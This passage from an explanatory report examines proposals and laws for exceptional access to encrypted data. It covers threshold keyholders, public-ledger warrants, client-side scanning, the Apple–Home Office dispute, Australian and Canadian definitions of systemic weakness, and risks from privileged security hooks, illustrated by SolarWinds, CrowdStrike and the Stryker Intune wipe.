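Companies were already fixing the weakness that the proposal depends on. In Signal, users' phones manage group membership, so the server cannot add anyone without a participant's help. Researchers have designed directories that publish a commitment to every user's keys, which makes it hard to add a device secretly. Green thought in 2018 that the method would still work on WhatsApp and iMessage. If they set out to fix this known weakness too, the law would have to stop them for the proposal to work. Green warned against this, writing that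 "we should not entomb those flaws in concrete".

### Access that costs money

Charles Wright and Mayank Varia (2018) proposed encryption that anyone can break at a price. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) explains that a user's phone would generate session keys that a government could recover with enough computing power. The government would pay for a large initial computation, then between $1,000 and $1 million for each message, depending on how difficult the designers made recovery.

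The price is meant to prevent mass surveillance. At $1,000 per message, reading a hundred of Maya's messages would cost $100,000, which the police might pay in a murder case, but reading a billion messages would cost $1 trillion. Nobody holds a copy of the key, so an intruder has none to steal.

But the computation works without a warrant, and Wagner and colleagues note that people other than the police could use the scheme and that its use leaves no public record. A foreign intelligence service might pay $1 million to read one message from a defence minister. Reading messages would also get cheaper as the price of computing fell, as happened with export-grade encryption. If that price halved every two years, a recorded message that cost $1,000 to read today would cost about $31 in ten years. Designers could make the puzzles harder for new messages, but not for those already recorded.

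Green and colleagues doubt that the police would accept a system that puts a price on legitimate investigations. A rich agency could read messages that a small-town force could not, however serious the crime.

### Access that leaves a public record

Secret misuse is harder if every use of an access point produces a public record. In *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021), Martin Kleppmann proposes a system in which each interception creates an entry in a public log. Each entry covers a single device, so anyone can count the intercepted devices. A board with legal powers to stop abuse checks that every entry has a genuine warrant naming a person suspected of a serious crime.

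Green and colleagues go further and make decryption mathematically impossible without a public entry. Their simpler system covers only messages sent after a warrant takes effect:

1. The police ask a judge for a warrant, $w$, which might cover all messages to Maya for 30 days.
2. If the judge approves it, the police publish a notice on a public ledger, a record that nobody can alter. The notice contains a proof that the warrant obeys rules set in advance, such as a limit on the number of targets. It also contains the warrant in encrypted form, and whatever details the rules make public.
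3. Before Tom's phone sends a message, it fetches the latest notice. It then encrypts the message once for Maya and once for the police.
4. The police try to decrypt their copy. What they get depends on whether the warrant covers the message:

$$\text{result} = \begin{cases} \text{the message} & \text{if } w \text{ covers it} \\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tom's phone gets no information about whom the police are watching, and the police learn nothing about messages outside the warrant. Even a corrupt judge working with corrupt police could not read a message without first publishing a notice. The paper calls this "abuse resistant", meaning that abuse is possible but the public can detect it and then replace the keys. Somebody would still have to notice one false warrant among thousands of real ones, and Kleppmann gives that job to his board.

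Reading old messages is much harder. When Tom's phone encrypts a message, nobody knows whether a court will want it in two years, and a master key for all old messages could leak without trace. Green and colleagues address this with "extractable witness encryption", which locks a message so that only somebody with a proof of a stated fact can open it. Here the proof would have to show that a judge has approved a relevant warrant and the police have published the notice. Cryptographers can build such locks for a few kinds of statement, but a version for all statements probably doesn't exist. Green and colleagues also prove that any system that meets their definition and can open old messages would itself provide such a lock for some related set of statements.

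The proof doesn't rule out safe access to old messages, because a suitable set may be easy to handle. It shows that the obstacle is more than a lack of engineering effort. It also supports the argument from forward secrecy, since the system for new messages needs no key that can open old ones.

Green and colleagues say they are not proposing a system for real use. Criminals could encrypt their messages a second time, and police often want the old messages that are hardest to provide.

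Newer work has applied similar safeguards to identities. Wagner and colleagues designed Seldom, an anonymity network based on Tor, which hides users' internet addresses by routing their traffic through several relays. Seldom stores each user's address in encrypted form. Police who see suspicious traffic leaving the network can ask a consortium of independent organisations to reveal the address behind it, and the public learns the details after a delay. Storing two years of encrypted addresses for a network of Tor's size would take at most 636 terabytes, which is affordable. Seldom does not let anyone read encrypted content. Its database of outgoing connections is a weak spot, because the operators can see which sites users contact and when, though not who the users are. Criminals would presumably stay with Tor, but the designers mainly want to attract law-abiding people who avoid it.

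*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity escrow for AI agents in China and accepts that the burden of proof lies with whoever designs an escrow system. Governments have shown little interest in such work. Lear's *Alice and Bob Don't Live Here Anymore* (2025) observes that researchers have published several interception mechanisms that nobody uses.

### Dividing the power among several keyholders

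Threshold authorisation means that a set number of separate keyholders must agree before an action is possible. A common method makes the key a number in the equation of a curve. In $y = x^2 + 2x + 4$, for example, the secret is the 4. Five holders each get one point on the curve as their share: (1, 7), (2, 12), (3, 19), (4, 28) and (5, 39). Any three holders can combine their points to work out the curve and recover the 4, but two cannot, because infinitely many curves of this kind pass through any two points. Real systems use remainders, as in the Diffie–Hellman example, so that two points reveal nothing about the secret. Holders can also each do part of a decryption with their own share, so that nobody assembles the whole key.

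Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, and the five chances are independent. There are ten ways to pick three holders out of five. The chance that an attacker gets at least three is

$$10(0.02)^3(0.98)^2 + 5(0.02)^4(0.98) + (0.02)^5 \approx 0.000078$$

or about 0.008%, against 2% for a single holder. Splitting the key cuts the risk by a factor of more than 250.

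The calculation assumes that the holders fail separately. But they may all use the same model of secure hardware, the same software or the same system for checking warrants. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker finds a shared flaw, one fault that defeats all of them at once:

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000078 \approx 0.0101$$

| Arrangement | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| One holder | 2% |
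| Three of five, no shared flaw | 0.008% |
| Three of five, 1% shared flaw | 1.008% |
| Five of nine, 1% shared flaw | 1.000% |

In the third row, the shared flaw accounts for 99% of the risk, and adding four more holders makes almost no difference. The percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Money would be better spent on giving the holders different hardware and software than on recruiting more of them.

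The risk also depends on how often the holders replace their shares. If they do so every year, the risk without a shared flaw is 0.08% after ten years. If they never do, an attacker can combine shares stolen years apart. Each holder has an 18% chance of being compromised within the decade, so the chance that at least three are compromised rises to 4.6%.

Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler take the idea furthest. In their scheme for seized phones, the keyholders are other people's phones:

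1. Maya's phone secretly picks, say, 18 other phones at random as its delegates. It makes a new choice every week or month.
2. Police who have seized the phone get an encrypted list of the delegates from it, together with a random number.
3. A group of custodians, such as courts, civil rights groups and universities, checks the warrant and decrypts the list.
4. Officers track down at least 12 of the 18 delegates. Each delegate phone signs the random number, without its owner having to unlock it.
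5. Maya's phone checks the signatures and reveals its passcode.

The paper uses the same kind of calculation as above. An attacker who secretly controlled 15% of all phones would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of controlling 12 of Maya's delegates. With 35% of all phones, the chance would still be below 1%.

The design deliberately makes delegates laborious to find. If the FBI opened all the phones it failed to unlock in the year for which its count was disputed, probably between 1,000 and 2,000, agents would have to track down between 12,000 and 24,000 delegates. Each delegate's owner would learn that the police were unlocking somebody's phone, though not whose. A government could hardly do this to millions of people unnoticed. But the police would probably find the work intolerable, and the paper concedes that a government might respond by abolishing the delegates and keeping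 the rest of the system.

The paper also suggests a fallback in which the custodians' approval alone could unlock a phone after perhaps six months without an update. Someone who could block a phone's updates for that long would remove the delegates' protection without compromising any of them.

The one-in-a-million figure depends on the paper's stated assumption that the phones' secure chips have no flaws. The phones all have similar chips, so they would share any flaw. If the chance of such a flaw were 1% a year, the risk would again be about 1%, however many delegates each phone had. Cellebrite's and Grayshift's tools show that such flaws occur.

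### How many flaws new code brings

Nobody has measured the chance of a shared flaw in an access system. The closest evidence concerns how often programmers make mistakes in the software libraries that perform encryption. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, studied 312 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in eight such libraries between 2010 and 2020. (Specter and Weitzner had also worked on the 2015 report.)

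Only 27.2% of the vulnerabilities were mistakes in the cryptography, while 37.2% came from errors in handling memory, which can happen in any program written in C or C++. Among the most severe vulnerabilities, cryptographic mistakes made up only 4% to 11%, depending on the scoring system. In the three libraries with usable dates, the typical vulnerability was open to attack for about four years before a fix appeared.

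Larger changes brought more vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library, gained 1.19 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code added between 2010 and 2015. The figure was 0.45 for Mozilla's library, 0.40 for the operating system Ubuntu and 0.29 for Wireshark, a network traffic analyser. Blessing and colleagues conclude that cryptographic code is up to three times as risky as other code. That multiple depends entirely on OpenSSL, since Mozilla's figure is barely above Ubuntu's.

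A natural experiment supports the link between code size and flaws. In 2014, after the Heartbleed bug, two groups made slimmed-down copies of OpenSSL. One removed 22% of the code and avoided 25% of the 59 flaws that researchers later found in the original. The other, made by Google, removed 70% but avoided only 41%, which suggests that much of the code Google cut was relatively harmless.

As a rough estimate, an access feature with 5,000 lines of code would add about six vulnerabilities at OpenSSL's rate and one or two at Wireshark's. Most would not expose anyone's data, but the study does not show how many would. Any mistakes in the design itself, like the one Tromer found, would be additional.

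The finding weakens one argument for the newer proposals, because leaving the encryption alone removes only a small part of the danger if ordinary programming errors cause most vulnerabilities. Levy and Robinson stressed that a company would not have to "touch the encryption", and Ozzie and Savage also avoided major changes to it. Blessing and colleagues suggest that the ghost proposal, which changes both servers and apps, might be riskier than a scheme that makes a small change to the cryptography.

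### Scanning before encryption

Client-side scanning also leaves the encryption intact. Software on the user's phone reduces each picture to a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same if somebody crops or compresses the picture. The software compares this hash with those of known child abuse images before the phone encrypts the picture or sends it to the cloud. A match leads to a report. Apple announced a system of this kind for iCloud photos in August 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

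Scanning would restore some of the leads on child abuse that companies lose when they encrypt messages. It is also much narrower than key escrow in that it gives nobody a key to Maya's other messages.

Many of the experts behind the 2015 report opposed client-side scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that it searches everybody's phone without suspicion or a warrant, whereas even key escrow is supposed to start with a court order. Scanning can also reach files that never leave the phone. The software looks for whatever is on its list, so a government could order a company to add political material, and users could not tell because they see only fingerprints of the listed files. Criminals can also alter pictures until they no longer match.

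Having people inspect the pictures behind the list would only partly help. Wagner and colleagues explain that researchers have shown that someone can craft an image that looks like child abuse to a human reviewer but has the same fingerprint as a different picture, such as a protest poster. A reviewer would approve the image, and phones would then report people who had the poster.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a system scans enough pictures. If people send a billion pictures a day and the system wrongly matches one in a million, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. Requiring several matches before a report would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss people with only one or two illegal images.

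The critics are right that the list is an access point, because whoever controls it decides what a billion phones search for. But the danger comes mainly from governments and companies with authority over the list, and less from outside thieves, so *Bugs in Our Pockets* is partly an argument about how far to trust those institutions.

### Hacking instead of a mandate

Police can often get into a device that has no built-in access by exploiting its existing flaws. Researchers call this lawful hacking when a court permits it. Bellovin, Blaze, Clark and Landau proposed it for internet wiretaps in *Lawful Hacking* (2014). The FBI's dispute with Apple over a dead terrorist's iPhone in San Bernardino ended when an outside company opened the phone this way.

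Opening locked phones can be cheap. In 2018 a $15,000 tool opened 300 phones, or $50 a phone, and for $30,000 a police force could open as many as it had warrants for, according to Ars Technica (2018). CLEAR would probably have cost more. Bellovin and colleagues thought the police would have to pay for each phone CLEAR destroyed, possibly several hundred dollars each, and vendors would also have charged for their staff.

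Lawful hacking adds no new weaknesses to phones, but it gives the police and their suppliers a reason to keep existing ones secret, and criminals may find the same flaws in the meantime. The tools can also leak. Green reported that somebody had apparently stolen source code from Grayshift and was demanding two bitcoins from the company.

The police can't rely on software flaws for access either. The next update may fix a flaw that works today, and AI systems that find flaws quickly could make usable ones more common or much rarer. Governments that want access in every case will therefore still ask for a mandate.

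Green used the phone-cracking tools as evidence that nobody could build CLEAR's tamper-proof chip. The tools also make CLEAR look less dangerous, because any police force with $15,000 could already open the phones it would have weakened. That comparison changes over time, though, because Apple can fix a flaw as soon as it learns of one, while a mandate would require it to keep the access point working.

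## What current laws demand and how they define a systemic weakness

Laws that provide for exceptional access seldom describe the access point. They let a minister issue orders to particular companies, and the technical details stay in each order, which the company usually has to keep secret. Outside engineers therefore have no design to test and can only examine the statute, especially any limits it places on what an order may require.

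### How a British notice works

In Britain the order is called a technical capability notice. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give one to a communications company if she considers it necessary and proportionate and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, approves. The notice requires the company to keep a capability ready before a warrant arrives, but reading anything takes a separate warrant or authorisation. The argument against exceptional access starts from this requirement to maintain a capability in advance.

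A notice can require a company to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of that operator". It isn't clear whether this covers end-to-end encryption, because the user's phone encrypts the data with a key the company never holds, but the company wrote the encryption software.

Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the technical feasibility and the cost. She must also consider the public interest in secure telecommunications. Security is therefore one factor among several, and the law sets no absolute limit on the kinds of weakness a notice may require.

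The company then has to comply, and under section 255 of the Act it and its staff may not, without permission, reveal that the notice exists. The government can seek an injunction against a company that disobeys. A notice can cover things done abroad, but the government can enforce it against a foreign company only for certain purposes, which include interception but not hacking into devices. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it.

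A company that objects can ask for a review or complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It can also withdraw the feature the government objects to. Parliament made withdrawal harder in 2024 by requiring a company that asks for a review not to reduce its existing ability to provide data until the review ends.

### Apple and the Home Office

The first notice to Apple, reportedly from January 2025, concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud. By default, Apple keeps the keys to users' backups, photos and notes in its data centres and can decrypt this data for the police. With the setting on, only the user's devices hold those keys. In *Why we're challenging the UK Government's attempts to break encryption*, Liberty, a civil rights group that is suing the government, cites reports that the notice covered iCloud users worldwide.

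Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users on 21 February 2025, according to Hougen's *Apple Removes Advanced Data Protection for UK Users*. Apple's support page lists ten categories of data that lose the option of end-to-end encryption. Fifteen others, including stored passwords and health data, remain end-to-end encrypted by default, as do iMessage and FaceTime. Apple cannot switch the setting off remotely, so existing British users will have to turn it off themselves or lose their iCloud accounts. Apple had not set a deadline for this by 19 November 2026, according to a MacRumors report cited in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

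As far as is publicly known, Apple has not built a new access point in response to the notice. New British users have the same protection as people elsewhere who never turned the setting on, so the harm falls on those who would have chosen stronger protection. Liberty cites an estimate of about 40 million iCloud users in Britain, but only a fraction of them would have turned the setting on, and nobody has published how many.

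Apple challenged the notice in the tribunal, and the government asked for the whole case to stay secret. Hogarth and Milford (2025), two of Apple's barristers, reported that in April 2025 the judges refused to hide who the parties were or what the case was about. Liberty, the campaign group Privacy International and two individuals then brought their own claim. In July the tribunal planned a seven-day hearing on "assumed facts", according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, which would have let the lawyers argue in public about a notice the government would not admit existed. WhatsApp asked to join both cases, and the tribunal refused.

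American pressure then changed the dispute. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September for British users only. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that Apple still could not offer the setting in Britain (*Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*).

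Limiting the order to British accounts protects Americans less than it seems to. Suppose Tom, in Chicago, has turned on Advanced Data Protection, but Maya, in London, cannot. Her iCloud backup can include their conversation, and Apple holds the key to it. Anyone who gets that key can read what Tom wrote without accessing his account.

Apple brought a second complaint in July 2026. The government still would not confirm that any notice existed. In February 2026, the Information Commissioner had upheld the government's refusal to answer a freedom of information request on the subject (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

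### What the tribunal decided in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the tribunal ruled that the government had failed to show that confirming the notice would damage national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that "Anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about it. The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the press briefings on which several articles relied. According to a letter from two members of Congress quoted by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the government had also let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General while forbidding the company to discuss the details with Congress.

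The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. They agreed that publishing all the material would harm national security but left open which details they might release later. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can hear the first two entirely in public. These are whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second, notices would become much less useful against end-to-end encryption.

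The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. If the government gave the second notice in September 2025, it will expire in September 2027 unless ministers renew it, so the judgment may come shortly before they have to decide.

After the ruling, the government's spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators, Martin reported. That is fair for accounts with default protection. But Apple has no such ability for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, so it would have to regain access to the keys or withdraw the setting. The spokesperson also pointed to "strict safeguards". The judge's approval and the need for a warrant do restrain officials, but they do little against somebody who steals the keys.

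### Australia's ban

Australia gave its government a similar power in 2018 but added a limit that Britain lacks. An order must not require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its electronic protection, or stop it from fixing one.

The first version of the bill did not define "systemic weakness." When a parliamentary committee asked why, a Home Affairs official said it depended on each company's structure, so a weakness could be systemic at Apple but not at Microsoft, CIO reported. The head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to GCHQ, offered a more useful test, saying the government was not asking for help with one target if that help would put other people's information at risk.

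Parliament then tightened the ban, a change listed in a summary of the amendments, *The Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018*. The law now works in three parts:

- A weakness is systemic if it affects "a whole class of technology", but not if a company introduces it only into devices or services connected with a particular person.
- Even a weakness aimed at one person is unlawful if it is likely to endanger somebody else's information, which means creating a "material risk" that an unauthorised third party could get at it.
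- The ban covers building a new ability to decrypt, and anything that makes systemic methods of encryption or authentication less effective.

The third part appears to rule out key escrow for a messaging app. It probably rules out the ghost user too, since that requires a change to everyone's app. The first part is much vaguer, because a "class of technology" could mean all smartphones, all iPhones or all iPhones with a certain chip, and a case could depend on which meaning applies.

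The government's other safeguards deal mostly with fairness and oversight. An order cannot replace a warrant, and any part of an order that breaches the ban has no effect. The company normally recovers its reasonable costs, and the government publishes the number of orders each year. A company can also have a technical expert and a former judge assess whether a proposed capability order would create a systemic weakness. This is the most valuable safeguard for security because an expert examines an actual design. But the assessment is secret, so researchers who might notice a flaw, as Tromer did with CLEAR, never see the design.

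### Canada's version

Canada's government proposed comparable powers in Bill C-2 in June 2025 and, after strong opposition, introduced a revised version as Bill C-22 in March 2026. The bill would let the government require providers of electronic services to develop and maintain capabilities for lawful access. A provider would not have to comply if complying meant introducing a "systemic vulnerability" or leaving one unfixed.

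The revised Canadian bill defines a systemic weakness as a vulnerability in a service's electronic protections that creates a substantial risk that someone without the right or authority to do so could access secure information. This definition is simpler than Australia's because it doesn't depend on how many devices the weakness affects. But "substantial" sounds like a higher threshold than Australia's "material", so a Canadian provider might have to accept a risk that an Australian one could refuse.

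Both definitions concern access by *unauthorised* people. Access by police with a warrant doesn't count, however many users it could reach. That limit is reasonable for a security rule, but it doesn't protect against a government that authorises too much access.

### Podchasov v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights considered the problem under the right to privacy. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide information for decrypting the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. The six had used Telegram's end-to-end encrypted "secret chats". Telegram replied that it could not comply without creating a weakness that would affect everybody. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, challenged the order in the Russian courts and lost.

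In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* that Russia had violated Podchasov's right to respect for private life. It objected to the law's requirement to store everyone's communications and to the security services' easy access to them. It also accepted that decrypting the secret chats would apparently weaken protection for all users, and held that a legal duty that risked this was disproportionate, even though the FSB had named only six people.

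For this kind of messenger, the court accepted the fourth step of the argument against exceptional access, that one weakness exposes everyone. The judgment doesn't ban exceptional access in general, because it rests on a factual premise about what Telegram would have had to do. A government whose design affected only its target could argue that its case was different.

British courts must take the European court's rulings into account, and Apple argues, among other things, that the notice interferes with Convention rights more than its aim requires. *Podchasov* helps Apple, but the cases differ because Apple could comply by withdrawing an optional setting in one country. The government can therefore argue that nobody else's encryption gets weaker. Apple can answer that millions of British people under no suspicion lose the option.

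### One tool, one phone

Suppose police seize Maya's locked phone and order the manufacturer to write software that removes the limit on passcode guesses. The police intend to use it only on her phone. Whether the software creates a systemic weakness depends on which other devices it could unlock.

The manufacturer could sign the software so that it runs only on Maya's phone, identified by its serial number. A thief who copied the software could not use it on Tom's phone without the manufacturer's signing key, which the manufacturer has to guard anyway. The order would then probably be lawful in Australia, because the weakness would affect one device and add little risk for anyone else.

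If the software runs on any phone of the same model, a stolen copy threatens every such phone that a thief can get hold of. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody steals it, and the manufacturer keeps it for five years:

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049$$

That is about a 5% chance that the tool escapes. Neither country's law gives a number for "material" or "substantial", so lawyers could argue either way. The police might offer to have the manufacturer delete the software after each use. But police forces have many locked phones, and a manufacturer that expects an order every week will keep the software or at least the means to rebuild it. The risk from each order may look small on its own, but together the orders create a standing capability.

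| Legal test | Escrow key for a messenger | Tool that works only on Maya's phone | Tool that works on any phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Allowed if necessary and proportionate | Allowed if necessary and proportionate | Allowed if necessary and proportionate |
| Australia | Banned | Probably allowed | Depends on "material risk" |
| Canada's Bill C-22 | Provider probably exempt | Probably allowed | Depends on "substantial risk" |
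| *Podchasov* | Probably disproportionate | Probably allowed | Unclear |

These are interpretations of the legal texts, not court rulings. British law is also less permissive than its row in the table makes it look, because Convention rights limit what counts as proportionate.

The general-purpose tool should count as systemic because a thief could use it on any phone it opens, even if the police intended to use it only once. The Australian and Canadian definitions can both support this answer, but only if the person applying them considers what would happen after a theft. Technical experts can disagree about the chance of a theft as much as they do about the third step of the argument, so under these definitions the dispute continues in a legal setting.

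### The European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the British notice. In June 2025 the European Commission published a plan for giving police access to data and promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, which is meant to identify technical solutions that would allow lawful access while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Starting with the engineering is more sensible than passing a mandate and leaving companies to find a design. But that approach depends on an acceptable solution existing, and so far no published design is ready for general use. Every EU member state is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so *Podchasov* would apply to a law like Russia's.

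The more immediate dispute is over scanning for child abuse images. In 2022 the Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan users' messages, including encrypted ones, which in practice would have meant client-side scanning. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, and the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their own position in November 2025. Companies may scan voluntarily under a temporary exception to EU privacy law. The EU has extended that exception until 2028, Euronews reported.

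Voluntary scanning produces few leads from end-to-end encrypted services unless the company chooses to scan on the user's phone, which the temporary rules don't require.

### Liability in the United States

American federal law does not require messaging companies to be able to decrypt their users' messages. The STOP CSAM Act (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) would put pressure on encryption in another way. Senator Josh Hawley announced in July 2026 that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act. On 4 December, Mullin expected a vote on the final bill the following week and warned that attaching the act to must-pass legislation would sharply limit debate.

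As introduced in 2025, the act would let victims sue companies that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host abuse material or help others to exploit children. It would not order companies to provide access, and no official would specify a design. The danger to encryption comes from the word "recklessly". A victim's lawyer could argue that a company that knew abusers used its service was reckless to adopt a system that prevented it from seeing their messages.

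As a safeguard, the bill lets a company defend itself by showing that it was technologically impossible to remove the material without compromising encryption. But the company has to prove this, possibly after years of expensive litigation. A small non-profit messenger might not survive even one such case, though Meta could afford many. Some companies would probably scan content on users' phones or abandon end-to-end encryption to avoid the risk.

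Supporters have a reasonable case too. Companies profit from services that abusers use, and victims currently have few ways to hold the companies responsible. Liability also leaves a company free to reduce abuse without building an access point, such as by making messages easier to report or limiting how strangers contact children.

The five-step argument therefore applies only indirectly to the STOP CSAM Act. The first step is missing, because a company could comply without having a standing capability to decrypt. The other steps become relevant if fear of lawsuits leads the company to build one. Unlike a British notice, that decision would not need a judge's approval, and the company could announce it or keep it secret.

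## Privileged access in security software and management tools

Most large organisations already give someone standing access to all their computers, usually by choice. They run security software that can inspect every file, accept updates that replace their programs, and use consoles that can erase thousands of laptops. These are privileged hooks, interfaces through which a defensive or management system can inspect, change or disable the machines it protects. The five-step argument against exceptional access doesn't depend on encryption at any step, so it should apply to these hooks too.

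### Three kinds of hook

A hospital might install an endpoint security agent, a program that watches for attacks, on its employees' laptops. Part of the agent usually sits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. If an employee opens an attachment that tries to start a malicious program, Windows notifies the agent, which can stop the program before it runs. The agent loads while the laptop is starting up, so it can catch malicious software that loads before ordinary programs. Running in the kernel also makes the agent hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights, according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024).

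The agent takes instructions from its vendor, whose engineers write new detection rules, and from the hospital's administrators, who change its settings. In CrowdStrike's agent, Falcon, both kinds of change arrive in what the company calls channel files (CrowdStrike, 2024). According to Plushcap's *Tech Analysis*, Falcon protects against forged files mainly by accepting connections only from a server with the right certificate, checking each file for alterations, and restricting which programs on the laptop can access the files.

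Updates to a program arrive through a signed update channel. The vendor builds a new version and signs it with a private key, and Maya's laptop checks the signature with the matching public key before installing anything. (Supporters of escrow cite these signing keys as proof that companies can guard an access key.)

The hospital's IT staff also have a device-management console, such as Microsoft Intune. An administrator signs in to a website, usually with a password and a second proof of identity, and can then install software on a device, run commands on it or wipe it. Wiping is meant for lost and stolen devices.

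| Hook | Who issues commands | Main check | What a command can do | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agent | Vendor and customer's administrators | Server certificate and file checks | Inspect activity, block programs | Up to all the vendor's customers |
| Update channel | Vendor | Digital signature | Replace the program | Every customer who installs the update |
| Management console | Customer's administrators | Sign-in, sometimes a second approval | Install software, run commands, wipe devices | One organisation's devices |

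These checks establish where a command came from, but not whether it is safe to carry out.

### SolarWinds: a genuine signature on an altered program

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that organisations used to monitor their networks. Orion needed wide access to do its job. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service turned its update channel against its customers:

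1. They broke into SolarWinds and planted a program on the system that built Orion.
2. When that system built a new version, the planted program swapped in an altered file and afterwards put the original back. Developers who read the source code saw nothing wrong.
3. SolarWinds signed the altered version with its genuine key and began distributing it in March 2020.
4. On a customer's network, the hidden code waited for up to two weeks before contacting the hackers.
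5. The hackers chose the customers worth pursuing and used their foothold to go deeper.

FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, discovered the operation in December 2020, about nine months after the first altered updates. Up to 18,000 customers had installed them. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers had gone on to exploit, roughly 0.6% of the customers exposed.

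The hackers didn't need to steal the signing key because SolarWinds signed their code itself. Juniper's customers had earlier received a compromised update in much the same way. Protecting a signing key is therefore only part of keeping updates secure.

The 0.6% also qualifies the claim that one compromise exposes everyone. All 18,000 customers were exposed, but each further intrusion took skilled work and risked discovery, so the hackers were selective. A thief with an escrow key would have less reason for restraint, since decrypting recorded messages takes little effort and doesn't require breaking into anyone's machine.

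### CrowdStrike: an accident that measured the reach

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software, rather than an attack on the company, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers (Warren, 2024, *Microsoft’s new Windows Resiliency Initiative aims to avoid another CrowdStrike incident*).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company had added a feature for spotting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition allowed each detection rule to test 21 values, but the code in the agent supplied only 20. For months this did no harm because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last place, so the agent never tried to read the missing value. Then CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did test it, and the agent read past the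 end of its list into memory that it could not use. Because the agent was running in the kernel, the error crashed the whole machine instead of a single program.

Several safeguards missed the error. CrowdStrike's tests used the wildcard, and its software for validating new rules was written as if the agent would supply all 21 values. Microsoft's certification programme tests each release of the agent with the rules current at the time. But CrowdStrike treats later rules as configuration data, not code, so it can send them without a new certificate. It also sent this rule without a staged rollout, in which a few machines would have received it first.

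CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many machines were crashing every time they started and could not download the correction. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, according to Geller (2026), a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive. About 99% of Falcon agents on Windows were back online by 29 July.

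The CrowdStrike accident shows how far and how fast one command can travel through such a channel. An attacker in control of the same channel could have done at least as much damage and would not have withdrawn the file. An accident can't show that attackers are able to get into the channel, however, and CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that nobody could have used this particular bug to run their own code or gain extra privileges.

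CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the fault would have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Staging protects less well against an attacker, whose code can stay dormant until the last stage is complete. The SolarWinds code was already designed to stay dormant for two weeks.

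An agent can also contain flaws that help an intruder directly. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Investigates FalconFlank Zero-Day as PoC Reaches SYSTEM* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike was investigating a published technique called FalconFlank in September 2026. The technique reportedly gives an intruder SYSTEM rights, which allow almost complete control of a Windows machine. Such a flaw usually helps only someone who already has some access to the machine, so it is much less dangerous than control of the vendor's channel.

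### Consoles in the wrong hands

On 11 March 2026 hackers attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) report a global disruption of its internal Microsoft systems that held up orders, manufacturing and shipping. Its medical devices kept working, but the shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations.

Stryker's first statement to the press did not explain how the attackers had caused this. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, that the attackers appeared to have used Intune to send a wipe command to every connected device. The research group Cisco Talos also thought they had probably reached the Intune console, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) responded with an alert, to which Stryker and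 Microsoft contributed, on preventing the misuse of "legitimate endpoint management software". The alert comes close to official confirmation that the console was misused, though it does not describe the wipe.

Handala, an Iran-linked group that claimed responsibility for the attack, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reports that a source told BleepingComputer the number was in the thousands. The lower figure is safer because Handala had reason to exaggerate. One employee said the wipe also erased personal phones that staff used for work email.

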